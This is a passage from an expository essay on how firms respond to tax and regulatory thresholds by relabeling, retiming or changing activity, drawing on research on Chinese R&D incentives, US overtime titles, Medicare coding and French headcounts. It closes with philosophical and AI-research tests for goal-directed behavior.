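The 24.2 percent is a share of all the research these firms report, including what they would have done without the program. Relabeling makes up a much larger share of the increase. The company in the table reports 9 million yuan at the threshold. If it relabeled at the average rate, about 2.2 million of that was relabeled and 6.8 million was real research. If the program raised its real research by 16.4 percent, it would have spent about 5.9 million without the program. Its reported research therefore rose by 3.1 million, of which only about 1 million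 was new research.

This calculation is rough because it combines an average with a median, but it suggests that less than a third of the increase was new research. In the 2020 revision of their working paper, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018) say that relabeling made up a quarter of the increase, but their model defines that quarter as a share of the total.

The estimate of ε is 0.09, which Chen and colleagues describe as a 9 percent rise in productivity when real research doubles, although their logarithmic formula gives about 6.5 percent. In the example, real research rises by 16.4 percent and productivity by about 1.4 percent, but reported research rises by 54 percent. An economist who relied on tax returns would divide the productivity gain by the reported increase and get an ε of only about 0.03, because reported research includes renamed office costs that did nothing for productivity.

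This error could lead a government to conclude that its firms are bad at research. In a 2018 study, König and others found that research raised productivity less in mainland China than in Taiwan, and they suggested misreporting as a possible reason. Chen and colleagues' results support that explanation.

Ignoring relabeling can also make research look too valuable. In the model, firms are more willing to move up to the threshold if research earns them more, so an economist who assumed that all the bunching was real would overestimate the return to research. Starting from productivity instead would lead the economist to underestimate it.

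### Thresholds and tax credits

Many governments in Europe and North America instead offer a tax credit, which reduces a firm's tax by a fraction of what it spends on research. Chen and colleagues simulated a credit like the American one, worth 20 percent of research spending above a firm's usual level. The ratio of tax revenue lost to real research gained is 0.15 for the credit if nobody relabels, and about 2.5 for the Chinese program, which cuts the tax on a firm's entire profit to obtain a little more research.

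If firms relabel 24 percent of the research they report under the credit too, the credit's cost ratio rises to 4.13. In the formula, this describes a firm that would have done 100 units of research without the credit, does 101.2 with it, and reports 133. The government pays the firm about 5 units for 1.2 units of new research.

Chen and colleagues expect relabeling to be easier under a credit, because the tax agency has to check every firm that claims one, while a threshold program lets it concentrate on the firms that apply for certification. This is plausible, but they assume it rather than estimate it. The two policies cost the same if firms relabel about 14 percent of their reported research under the credit, so a country whose auditors can keep relabeling below that level may do better with a credit.

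A threshold program also becomes less efficient as it becomes more generous, because larger tax cuts and lower thresholds attract firms with worse projects. With a 6 percent threshold, lowering the special tax rate from 21 to 10 percent would increase the relabeled share by almost 10 percentage points.

If research benefits only the firm that does it, Chen and colleagues estimate that the program reduces welfare by 0.14 percent, almost entirely because of certification and relabeling costs. That may be too pessimistic, because they count the whole relabeling cost as wasted resources. They describe this cost as a risk of punishment, and, as Chetty argued, a fine is a transfer to the government. If firms also learn from one another's research, the program breaks even when doubling research at all firms that do any raises each firm's productivity by a further 6.9 percent through that learning.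 Chen and colleagues cite estimates of around 20 percent for this effect.

### Royalties that became production costs

The American tax law of 2017 gave large companies a reason to relabel a different kind of expense. It introduced a minimum tax, the Base Erosion and Anti-Abuse Tax (BEAT), on companies with average yearly receipts above $500 million and substantial payments to foreign affiliates. To calculate the tax, a company adds its deductions for those payments, such as a royalty paid to its Irish subsidiary, back to its taxable income. But it does not add back the cost of goods sold, which is what it spends to make or buy its products. If the company can treat the royalty as part of that cost, it may owe less minimum tax, while its ordinary taxable income stays the same.

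Kelley, Lewellen and colleagues (2023), in *Just BEAT it*, could not see the American parent companies' separate accounts, so they used the accounts of the foreign subsidiaries that received the payments. A subsidiary usually records a royalty as "other income", but it records a payment for goods as sales. They followed nearly 25,000 foreign subsidiaries in 48 countries from 2011 to 2018, compared American groups above and below the $500 million threshold, and then subtracted the same difference for groups from the other six G7 countries.

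After the law took effect, sales at the subsidiaries of large American companies grew 6.8 percentage points more than expected, but the subsidiaries' profitability did not change. If they had been selling more, their profits would probably have grown too, so they most likely reclassified existing activity. Kelley and colleagues estimate that the reclassification reduced American taxes by about $6 billion in 2018.

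The new label may have been accurate, because the tax law defines the cost of goods sold broadly enough to include some royalties and management fees. But relabeling required companies to change their accounting systems, and Kelley and colleagues find some evidence that the affected companies then took longer to announce their earnings and made less accurate forecasts.

### Did American companies cut research in 2022?

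Starting in 2022, the 2017 law also made research more expensive after tax. Until then, companies could deduct domestic research costs immediately. Under the new rule, they deducted 10 percent in the first year, 20 percent in each of the next four and the remaining 10 percent in the sixth. In *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D*, Cowx, Lester and Nessa (2025) give the example of a company that spends $304 million on research, the average in their sample. At the 21 percent tax rate, its first-year tax saving falls from $63.8 million to $6.4 million. Because the rest comes later, the total saving is worth $53.0 million in present value.

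Cowx and colleagues compared companies whose financial year ended in December 2022, which were subject to the rule that year, with companies whose year ended between September and November, which were not yet. The affected companies' cash taxes rose by about 10 percent of their pre-tax income, and their research spending fell by 4.5 percent relative to the other group. Among the most research-intensive companies, it fell by 11.6 percent, or $18.0 billion in total.

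The rule also gave companies a reason to stop calling work research. Leaving aside the separate research credit, in 2021 the furniture maker could deduct the engineer's full salary whether it called the work research or maintenance. In 2022 it could still deduct all of a maintenance salary, but only a tenth of a research salary in the first year. A fall in the research reported on tax returns could therefore have come entirely from relabeling.

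Cowx and colleagues measured research spending from financial statements, where renaming an expense does not by itself save tax. This makes a real cut more likely but does not rule out relabeling. Kelley and colleagues point out that American tax officials can be critical of companies that record a transaction differently in their internal accounts and on their tax returns, so some companies may have changed the label in both.

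Companies that were short of cash cut their research. Others largely maintained it, but bought back fewer of their own shares and invested less in equipment. We would expect this if a large tax bill had forced companies to find money, but those short of cash also had the most to gain from relabeling. Wages make up at least half of research spending, so figures on how many researchers the companies employed would help show whether the cuts were real.

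Firms may also have only postponed some of the research they cut. Many executives expected Congress to repeal the rule, which gave them a reason to wait until they could deduct the full cost again. A single year of data cannot show whether a project was postponed or abandoned.

### A lenient audit rule attracts false labels

The label a firm gives an activity can affect both how much tax the firm owes and how closely the tax agency examines it. Hämäläinen, Ferraz and Castillo Ramos (2026), in *Optimal Hybrid Tax Enforcement*, model an agency that uses firms' own classifications to decide whom to audit. Their example divides activities into "ordinary" ones and ones "eligible" for special treatment, as research might be.

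The agency cannot afford to audit every firm, so it audits only some of those that report a profit below a cutoff. If a firm caught evading must pay twice the tax it evaded, a 50% chance of an audit is enough to deter evasion. A firm whose true profit is above the cutoff reports exactly the cutoff, because that is the lowest profit it can report without risking an audit.

The agency may want a higher cutoff for ordinary firms if, for instance, they tend to be more profitable. Hämäläinen and colleagues use symbols, but suppose the tax rate is 20 percent and the cutoffs are $100,000 for eligible firms and $200,000 for ordinary ones. An ordinary firm with a profit of $300,000 owes $60,000. It reports $200,000 and pays $40,000 if it classifies itself correctly, but it can report $100,000 and pay $20,000 if it calls itself eligible. Every ordinary firm earning more than $100,000 has a similar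 reason to call itself eligible, so none of them ends up subject to the higher cutoff.

To prevent this, the agency can check the classification of firms that call themselves eligible and report at least $100,000 but less than $200,000. This costs less than auditing a firm's profit. Suppose the agency checks half of these firms, and a false label leads to a full audit. The ordinary firm that reports $100,000 as "eligible" then pays $20,000 in tax and has a 50% chance of paying another $80,000, twice the $40,000 it evaded. Its expected bill is $60,000, so it prefers to label itself correctly and pay $40,000.

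Hämäläinen and colleagues prove that the agency needs to cover all reports below the highest cutoff with either profit audits or classification checks. That can be expensive, because every truly eligible firm with a profit above $100,000 also reports exactly $100,000 and may face a check.

In their numerical illustration, the lost tax is 0.151 if the agency ignores firms' classifications, and would be 0.140 if all firms classified themselves truthfully. With the best mix of audits and checks it is 0.148, so the cost of checking uses up most of the potential gain. If the agency relies on the classifications without checking them, the loss rises to 0.186, 23 percent more than if it ignored them.

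The drop in administrative expenses is better evidence of relabeling than the bunching that Chen and colleagues found in China, because firms can also reach the 3 percent threshold honestly. Even if the tax agency caught every false label, a firm at 2.8 percent might do just enough extra research to reach 3 percent, and firms would still bunch there. Hämäläinen and colleagues suggest that such bunching in classification data may be a sign that the agency is not checking enough, but their model fixes each firm's true class, so firms can change only what they report.

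## Do firms relabel in response to regulation as they do to taxes?

An American employer can save on wages by calling a clerk a manager, much as a Chinese manufacturer could save tax by classifying its office costs as research. The money a firm gains or loses under a regulation can also depend on headcounts and reporting dates, and firms adjust those too. It is often unclear whether the underlying activity also changes.

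### Managers who clean carpets

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 requires American employers to pay one and a half times the regular wage for each hour beyond 40 in a week. Employers don't owe overtime to employees who receive a fixed salary at or above a threshold and whose work consists mainly of executive, administrative or professional duties. An executive, for example, has to run a business or department, supervise at least two people and have a say in hiring and firing. From 2004 until 2020 the federal threshold was $455 a week, or $23,660 a year.

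An outsider can usually verify a salary, but often has only the job title as a guide to someone's duties. Cohen, Gurun and Ozel (2023), in *Too Many Managers*, therefore examined the titles in 450,025 full-time job postings from 2010 to 2018 with weekly pay within $50 of the $455 threshold. They counted a title as managerial if it contained a word such as "manager", "supervisor", "coordinator" or "lead".

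Salaried jobs with managerial titles made up 1.4 percent of postings that paid $430 to $455, and 6.9 percent of those that paid $455 to $480. This nearly fivefold rise is partly due to an unusually low starting point, since the share was 2.8 percent among postings that paid $405 to $430. Firms may have caused that dip by raising the pay of some of these jobs above the $455 threshold. When Cohen and colleagues compared postings by the same firm and controlled for pay, education and experience, the share rose by 1.5 percentage points from a base of 1.9 percent, an increase of about 80 percent.

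Better-paid jobs are more often managerial, but this doesn't explain a jump at exactly $455. There was no such jump at $405 or $505, or at $455 in the five states that set their own thresholds. In those states, salaried managerial jobs became more common just above the state threshold.

The same comparison shows that hourly jobs with managerial titles were 2.4 percentage points less common above $455. Together, the two estimates imply that managerial titles as a whole were no more common above the threshold than below it. Some firms may have given a clerk a managerial title, while others may have kept the title of someone they already called a shift manager and replaced the hourly wage with a salary. Either change can help a firm avoid overtime. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the switch to a salary explains part of the pattern.

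It is harder to establish what work these employees did. Cohen and colleagues did not compare duties posting by posting, but they give pairs of titles for what appears to be the same work, such as "carpet cleaner" and "carpet shampoo manager", or "front desk clerk" and "director of first impressions". They also read the managerial titles and judged that 256 sounded fake. Salaried jobs with these titles were more than twice as common just above the threshold as just below it, but they were still only about one posting in a thousand.

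Lawsuits provide better evidence about duties. Store managers at the Family Dollar chain said they worked 60 to 90 hours a week, mostly stocking shelves, unloading trucks and running cash registers, and spent only five to ten hours managing. A court awarded 1,424 of them a total of $35 million in unpaid overtime. The Department of Labor was also more likely to find violations at firms that had advertised salaried managerial jobs paying just above the overtime threshold.

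Cohen and colleagues estimate that a firm saves 13.5 percent of pay on each such "manager", assuming an average of 3.6 overtime hours a week. For someone who earns $455 for 40 hours, time and a half for those extra hours comes to $3,194 a year, or 13.5 percent of the salary. The average comes from government statistics rather than records of these managers' hours. At the same rate, someone who worked 60 hours a week would be owed about $340 in weekly overtime, or three-quarters of the salary. But a firm that had to pay for the extra hours might have asked for fewer of them.

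The titles may also make employees more likely to leave. At firms that used them heavily, yearly turnover was 3.8 percentage points higher than the average of 15.1 percent, a relative increase of 25 percent. Cohen and colleagues put the cost of this extra turnover at 4 to 5 percent of wages, but they multiply the cost of replacing a worker, 16 to 20 percent of annual pay, by the 25 percent relative increase. Multiplying by the 3.8 percentage point increase, as they should have, gives a cost below 1 percent of wages, which makes the titles even more profitable than the paper suggests.

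### Where workers have less bargaining power

In the furniture maker's cost model, a firm relabels until relabeling one more dollar would cost as much as it saves. A false title costs the firm more when the employee can easily find another job or complain to a union. Cohen and colleagues tested this by giving each state one point for each of four conditions that favor employers: low union membership, high unemployment, few job openings, and a "right-to-work" law, which bars contracts that require employees to join a union or pay it dues. Salaried managerial jobs just above the threshold were 53 to 62 percent more likely in a state with four points than in one with none. Florida was at the high extreme and Minnesota at the low one, according to NBER's *Firms Inflate Job Titles to Avoid Paying Workers Overtime* (2023).

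The same company also advertised more of these jobs in states where employers had more power. Low wages could explain part of this, because pay is often low where unions are weak, and a job that pays $460 a week is more likely to be a real supervisor's job where pay is low. But low pay alone would not explain why the jump at the threshold was also larger in these states.

The chance of a penalty matters too. Cohen and colleagues estimate that firms use such titles to avoid paying about $4 billion in overtime a year, while the Department of Labor recovered $226 million in back wages in 2019. The $4 billion estimate is rough because it applies the average of 3.6 overtime hours to managers who earn up to $50,000, far above the pay range in the main study.

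### Paying more to keep an exemption

The overtime law also gives employers a reason to send people home after 40 hours, which is the real response its supporters wanted. Goff (2022) uses the cluster of weekly paychecks for exactly 40 hours to estimate how much the law reduces hours worked.

If a state raises the salary threshold for overtime exemption, a firm can keep an employee exempt by raising the employee's pay. *The Labor Market Effects of Expanding Overtime Coverage* (Quach 2026) studies 19 such increases between 2014 and 2021, using payroll records that cover more than a tenth of the American workforce. In the month a new threshold took effect, the number of salaried jobs that paid between the old and new thresholds fell by 21 percent. About three-quarters of the missing jobs reappeared just above the new threshold because employers had raised the salaries. About half of the rest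 became hourly jobs. Employment fell by the remainder, an amount too small to distinguish from zero.

Employees whose pay rose above the threshold gained about 8.5 percent, assuming nobody else got a raise. Quach found no effect on working hours in a separate government survey. The raises are therefore hard to classify as either relabeling or a real response. They were more than relabeling because they cost the employer money, but the employees seem to have kept doing the same work.

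Quach (2025), in *Wage Hysteresis and Entitlement Effects*, found that employers raised salaries even for a threshold that never took effect, and that workers' earnings stayed higher. In 2016 the federal government planned to double the $455 threshold to $913, but a court blocked the change about a week before it was due to start. A raise is hard to take back, whereas an employer that pays a December bonus early just pays less in December.

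### Sicker patients on paper

Medicare, the American public health insurance for people aged 65 and over, pays hospitals a set price for each admission, depending on the diagnosis. Many diagnoses have two codes, and the higher-paying one used to cover any patient who had complications or was at least 70. A reform in 1988 removed the age criterion. Medicare then recalculated the prices, and the price gap between the two codes widened much more for some diagnoses than for others.

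Suppose the price for pneumonia with complications rises by $1,000. A hospital could try to admit more of these patients or attract them with better care. It could also record complications more often for the patients it already has. NBER's *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* defines this last response, upcoding, as switching patients from low-paying to high-paying codes.

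A 1988 reform changed the prices for 43 percent of Medicare admissions. In *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, Dafny (2005) compared diagnoses with large and small price increases and found that hospitals responded mainly by upcoding, or recording patients under diagnoses that paid more. For-profit hospitals upcoded the most. Dafny found little evidence that hospitals admitted more patients with the diagnoses whose prices had risen most, or that they gave these patients more intensive or better care.

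This doesn't prove that hospitals care only about billing, since they control what their staff write on the chart but have limited control over how many people get pneumonia. Some of the added complications may also have been real ones that doctors hadn't previously recorded.

### Diagnosis codes in Medicare Advantage

More than half of people eligible for Medicare Advantage now choose one of its private plans over traditional Medicare. The government pays the insurer a yearly amount for each member, and more for members with more serious diagnoses. KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026) gives the example of a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure, for whom an insurer receives $10,943 a year. If the insurer searches his medical records and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity, it receives $12,911, even if his care stays the same.

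The new code in this example is accurate, but the government may still overpay because it sets the price of each diagnosis from the records of traditional Medicare, where doctors are paid for services and have less reason to write down every condition. Insurers can add diagnoses through questionnaires for their members or "chart reviews" of existing medical records, sometimes with AI tools. KFF found that chart reviews increased the payment for one in six members.

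The latest official estimate comes from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. The government summarizes each Medicare Advantage member's expected cost in a risk score. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) projects that these members' scores will be about 10 percent higher in 2026 than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. An adjustment required by law lowers every member's score by 5.9 percent, which leaves the scores about 4 percent too high (1.10 × 0.941 ≈ 1.04). The excess accounts for an estimated $22 billion of the $615 billion in payments to the plans that year.

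Insurers differ widely around that average. In 2024 about 16 percent of members were in plans whose extra coding was smaller than the legal adjustment, while eight companies had scores more than 20 percent above those in traditional Medicare. Because the same adjustment applies to all insurers, some receive too little for their members' diagnoses and others still gain a lot.

The estimate assumes that any gap in scores remaining after adjustment for demographic differences comes from coding, not worse health (MedPAC, 2026). If members of private plans are sicker than similar people in traditional Medicare, the estimate is too high. MedPAC also acknowledges that the data often cannot distinguish more complete records from fraudulent ones.

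Officials at the agency that runs Medicare found a much smaller gap than the commission did, of 1.5 to 2 percent. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for the advocacy group Better Medicare Alliance, cites this as an objection to the commission's figure. KFF considers the two estimates consistent because coding tends to grow over time, and the officials calculated what the gap would have been in 2022 under the current payment formula, whereas the commission's figure is for 2026.

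The current formula, which the government phased in from 2024 to 2026, removed or changed some of the diagnoses that insurers had been recording most heavily. MedPAC estimates that it reduced the coding gap by 2.9 percentage points in each of the three years. In 2027 the government will also stop paying for diagnoses from chart reviews that are not linked to a visit with a health care provider. Unlinked diagnoses made up only a third of those that chart reviews added in 2022, and KFF points out that insurers could put more effort into linking their reviews to visits.

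The government expects the 2027 rule to reduce payments by 1.5 percent. Unlinked reviews raised risk scores by an estimated 1.8 percent in 2021, according to comments on the rule from Brookings (2026). Unless the reviews' contribution has grown a lot since then, the government seems to assume that insurers will recover only a small part of the lost diagnoses by other means.

### Forty-nine employees

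Many French labor laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. These firms must, for example, share profits with their workers and draw up a formal plan before large layoffs. French tax records show a cluster of firms with 49 employees and a sharp drop at 50.

Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen interpret the missing firms as lost growth in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016). In their model, more talented managers run larger firms, but some stop hiring at 49 employees to avoid the cost of the rules. They infer from the size of the gap above the threshold that the rules cost firms as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labor. They estimate the welfare loss at 3.4 percent of national output if wages are slow to fall, and 1.3 percent if wages can fall freely.

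Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and co-authors compared the headcounts that firms declare with payroll records for individual workers. The cluster at 49 is much weaker in the payroll records, which suggests that many firms had understated their workforce instead of limiting it. Suppose a furniture maker has 53 employees and declares 49. It hasn't turned down any orders, so the economy loses no output, but its workers miss out on their share of the profit. If many of the firms at 49 are like this one, the estimate of 3.4 percent is too high.

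A weaker cluster in the second record does not prove that firms lied. The legal headcount averages over the year, counts part-time workers as fractions and leaves out apprentices, so a figure calculated from payroll records may be off by one or two. Even if every firm in the cluster had exactly 49 employees, these errors would spread their payroll figures between 47 and 51, and much of the cluster would disappear. A better test would compare firms that declare 49 employees with firms that declare 44. Innocent errors should be about equally common in both groups, and should make the payroll figure too low about as often as too high. If the firms at 49 have more workers than they declare and the firms at 44 do not, the threshold is the likely reason.

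### The last day of the quarter

Bank regulators set a minimum for the leverage ratio, which is a bank's capital divided by its total assets. A bank with $30 billion of capital and $1,000 billion of assets has a ratio of 3 percent. If it sheds $100 billion of short-term assets on the day regulators measure the ratio and repays the money it borrowed to hold them, the ratio rises to 3.3 percent. The bank can rebuild its position the next morning.

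This works only if the ratio depends on a single day. Many European banks calculated the ratio from their balance sheet at the end of the quarter, while American banks had to use an average of daily balances. Shrinking by $100 billion for one day of a 90-day quarter lowers average assets by only about $1.1 billion and leaves the ratio at almost exactly 3 percent.

In the American repo market, banks borrow cash against securities, often overnight. Benjamin Munyan found in a 2015 paper for the U.S. Office of Financial Research that foreign banks withdrew an average of $170 billion from one large part of this market at the end of each quarter. These withdrawals were timing responses, since the banks really did borrow less for a few days, and their lenders had to put the cash elsewhere, but the borrowing then resumed.

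Before it collapsed in 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers relabeled some of its borrowing as well as changing its timing. It recorded some repo borrowing as sales of securities, although it had agreed to buy the securities back within days. According to the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, this took about $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of the second quarter of 2008. Lehman wanted to look safer to investors and credit-rating agencies, so this is not a clean example of a response to regulation.

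### When the harm doesn't depend on the label

If a tax agency discovers that a firm has relabeled income, it can collect the missing tax and add a fine. The extra diagnosis codes in Medicare Advantage are a similar problem, because the main harm is that the government pays too much. But overtime law is also meant to limit how long people work, and giving a carpet cleaner a manager's title doesn't make a 60-hour week less tiring. Similarly, if markets fall in the middle of February, a bank's $30 billion of capital has to cover losses on $1,000 billion of assets, not on the $900 billion it reports at the end of the quarter.

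So Feldstein's argument about taxes doesn't apply to such rules. He argued that a dollar missing from taxable income costs society the same whether the firm earned less or paid an accountant to move it. Suppose an overtime law removes 1,000 hours a week from an employer's overtime records. Employees go home earlier for 300 of those hours, but the other 700 are still worked by people the employer has reclassified as managers. The law has prevented 300 hours of overwork, but a regulator who looked only at the overtime records would think it had prevented 1,000.

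A regulator can often measure the activity more directly, for example by using daily balances, individual payroll records or the tasks an employee performs. But this takes more resources than reading a label, and the Department of Labor cannot check what every employee does. In 2019, after years of trying to start more investigations itself, it still relied on complaints for around 65 percent of its cases under the overtime and minimum wage law.

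False labels also affect the statistics that officials and researchers use. Between 2010 and 2021, the number of managers in the United States grew by 47 percent, while the number of other employees grew by 9 percent. Cohen and colleagues warn that studies that identify managers by title may include many people who manage no one. If employers give these titles to women more often than to men, for example, the figures will overstate women's progress into management.

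## Which kind of response is evidence of a robust objective?

A robust objective is an outcome that a system keeps securing by different means when something blocks its usual means or makes them costlier. For example, an employer that calls a carpet cleaner a manager may be trying to avoid overtime pay, or a clerk may have copied the title from an old job posting. The title alone fits both explanations, but the response to a ban on it would help tell them apart. An employer set on avoiding overtime pay would look for another way to avoid it, while the clerk would just type a different title.

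Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have proposed several tests for whether a system has a goal. They did not design these tests for tax returns, so applying them to the furniture maker is an inference from their work.

### The same end by different means

In the early 1950s, the philosophers Gerd Sommerhoff and Richard Braithwaite developed the idea of defining goals by behavior alone, so that one definition would cover people, animals and machines. Ernest Nagel defended a version of it in 1977 that relied on two properties, which Okasha (2022) explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. Plasticity means that a system can reach its goal by different routes and from different starting points. Persistence means that it adjusts itself to stay on course when something disturbs it. Nagel's example was the human body, which keeps the water content of the blood at about 90 percent.

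Writers often list Andrew Woodfield with this group, but he argued that the core idea of a goal involves wanting something, and that people extend the idea to other processes whose inner states resemble wanting. On that view, flexible behavior can be a sign of a goal, but it isn't what having a goal consists of.

Suppose the tax agency stops the furniture maker from deducting the engineer's salary as research. The firm starts holding back its December invoices until January. When the agency bans that too, the firm buys a delivery van it doesn't much need, because it can deduct the price at once. The firm shows plasticity by switching from relabeling to timing to a real response as each method is blocked. It shows persistence if profit is unusually high one autumn and the bookkeeper looks for extra deductions to bring it down. Relabeling the engineer's salary once is not evidence of either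 plasticity or persistence.

A marble released anywhere inside a bowl also ends up at the bottom, although nobody thinks it has a goal. Nagel added a condition to exclude such cases, but Okasha calls that condition somewhat obscure. People clearly have goals but often change them or give up. If the furniture maker pays the extra tax after losing its deduction, the owner may have wanted a lower tax bill but decided that pursuing one was no longer worth the trouble.

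### Does the goal help to predict the behavior?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we may treat something as having beliefs and desires if this helps us predict what it will do. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss some of his examples in *Agents and Devices*. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, and Newton's laws already predict the path. A thermostat is a borderline case because "turn on the heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. For a program that plays the board game Go, "it wants to win" is a much simpler description than a list of the program's internal settings.

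Orseau and colleagues turned this idea into a calculation. They moved an object around a grid with walls and four colored balloons, and compared two explanations of its path. A "device" follows fixed rules that depend only on its last move and what is in front of it, while an "agent" heads for one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. They started with even odds and applied Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. When the object went straight to a balloon, the odds favored an agent by more than 900 to 1. An agent was still the better explanation when the object took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36. When the object followed the walls, it could have seemed to want to avoid them, but the rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicted its path much better than any of the four goals did.

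A bookkeeper who puts every doubtful salary under "research" is like the object that followed the walls, because a short rule predicts the entries as well as a goal would. A firm that misses some tax savings is more like the object that took 66 steps, and may still be trying to lower its tax bill.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score for how much a goal helps with prediction. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid, with cheese to its left or right at random, and it moves toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. Someone who knows nothing about the mouse gives each direction a probability of one-half. Someone who assumes that the mouse is after the cheese, but makes mistakes, can do better. The method considers every level of competence the mouse might have and uses the one that fits best, which here gives a probability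 of 0.8 to the direction of the cheese. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that the goal-based prediction gives to the mouse's actual move, minus the logarithm for a blind guess:

(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that moves at random scores zero, and one that always moves toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

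Now suppose the bookkeeper must choose between two headings for each expense, and which heading saves tax varies from one expense to the next. If the bookkeeper picks the tax-saving heading 80 percent of the time, the firm also scores 0.19. The score is the same whether that heading saves $10 or $10,000, because MacDermott and colleagues designed the measure not to change when every payoff doubles. The score therefore reflects how well the goal predicts the choices, not how much the goal is worth to the firm. If the bookkeeper always picked the heading that raises the tax bill, the firm would score 0.69, the same as if the bookkeeper always picked the tax-saving one, because the tax bill predicts the choices perfectly in both cases.

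The score also depends on which outcome the researcher considers. Any fixed behavior gets the maximum score if the goal is the behavior itself, so a firm that always writes "research" gets the maximum score for the goal of writing "research". To learn anything from a label, the researcher has to consider an outcome beyond the label, such as the tax bill.

Even then, the score reflects only the circumstances in which the researcher observed the firm. If the research heading happens to save more tax on every expense, a bookkeeper who always uses it out of habit also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a goal may predict behavior well in some circumstances and badly in others, and they suggest changing the circumstances to test this.

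### Would the firm have acted differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives an earlier test based on changing the circumstances. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose a different one if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to fit a water pipe blocks the flow perfectly, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

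The furniture maker's responses can all pass or fail this test:

- **The saw.** The firm gave it up because it would earn 10.7 percent when the required return was about 10.9. If the government let the firm deduct the full price of a machine, the required return would be 10 percent. A firm that weighs after-tax returns would then buy the saw, while a firm that had merely stopped buying machines would not.
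- **The invoice.** The firm billed early because the tax rate was about to rise. If the rate were about to fall, a firm that chose its dates to save tax would bill late.
- **The engineer's salary.** The firm moved it to "research" because research costs earned a 150 percent deduction. If they earned only 50 percent, a firm that wanted to save tax would move the salary back to "maintenance", while a firm that was copying last year's return would leave it where it was.

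The test is whether a response would have changed if the response's effect on tax had changed. This applies equally to real responses, changes in timing and relabeling.

The firm also has to know about the change. Most high-earning Danes didn't know they could legally save tax by waiting for their December pay, so their failure to wait is weak evidence that they didn't care about tax.

It may also be unclear which system has the objective. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't count the thermostat alone as an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process does count. Similarly, accounting software that puts every doubtful salary under "research" won't adapt when the deduction changes,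 but the tax adviser who wrote its settings might. A furniture maker who bought the software and never looked at the settings may have no objective about research deductions.

Psychologists use a similar method to distinguish goals from habits in animals. Okasha describes two criteria that Anthony Dickinson set out in 2001. In the first test, a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, it is acting out of habit. In the second, the experimenter makes the food depend on a different action and checks whether the rat learns the new connection. Okasha thinks the second criterion is too demanding as a general requirement for animals, since an animal could act on a desire without being able to learn such connections.

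A tax-exempt year would make the furniture maker's reward unattractive. If the firm owed no tax whatever it reported, and could not use this year's deductions later, moving the salary to the research heading would save it nothing. A bookkeeper who still moved it would probably be following a habit, or pursuing something other than a lower tax bill.

### The case for relabeling

What outcome a firm pursues, how flexibly it pursues it, and how much it would give up for it are separate questions. An owner who knows 20 ways to save tax may drop each one as soon as it costs $100, while an owner who knows only one, such as moving the workshop abroad, may spend a large sum on it. People who disagree about which response is the best evidence of an objective may be answering different questions. The comparison of responses below is an inference from the tests above combined with the tax models.

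One could argue that relabeling is the best evidence of a robust objective, because the firm keeps its business as it was and changes only how it gets a lower tax bill. A firm might give up a saw because orders are down, but a company that elects S status changes little apart from its tax treatment, so it is hard to think of another reason for the election. Relabeling can therefore be good evidence that someone at the firm cares about the consequences of the label.

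But the argument is circular. A single relabeling shows that the firm used one means, but not that it would have found another. And because a label is so easy to change, a firm can end up with a favorable one without pursuing any goal. Okasha cites the Portia spider, which takes long detours around obstacles to reach its prey, even losing sight of it on the way, as if it had planned the route. Experiments showed that the spider chooses its direction at each moment by a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of vision.

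An outcome that is easy to reach is also weaker evidence. MacDermott and colleagues calculated their score for the best possible path across a grid with a cliff. It fell from 37.8 when one square counted as the goal to 16.8 when any of three did, because more paths then reached the goal. If 15 of the 20 headings that could plausibly describe the engineer's work save tax, a bookkeeper who picks one at random has a three in four chance of saving tax.

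### The case for a costly real response

Someone else might argue that a real response is better evidence because it costs the firm more. A firm can rename a salary in an hour even if it cares little about its tax bill, but it would give up machines and dismiss carpenters only if it cared a lot.

The furniture maker's figures contradict this. When the tax rate rises from 20 to 30 percent, giving up $7,900 of profit costs the firm about $2,000 after its savings on capital, and moving another $10,000 on paper costs it $2,500. Both responses cost an average of 25 cents per dollar removed from taxable income. The last dollar removed costs 30 cents either way because, as in Feldstein's argument, the firm would otherwise do more of the cheaper response.

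A firm that can adjust both responses in small steps will therefore pay up to 30 cents to remove the last dollar of taxable income, whichever response it uses. That limit doesn't show how much the owner dislikes tax, because 30 cents is the tax rate, and any owner who wanted more money would stop there. An owner who knowingly paid 40 cents to save 30 would show that they disliked tax for reasons other than money. An owner who stopped at 10 cents might value a clear conscience, or might not know about the remaining opportunities.

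The size of a response doesn't reliably show how strong the objective behind it is, because size also depends on how easy avoidance is, as Slemrod showed. An owner who moves $30,000 on paper may care no more about tax than one who moves $3,000 but faces stricter auditors.

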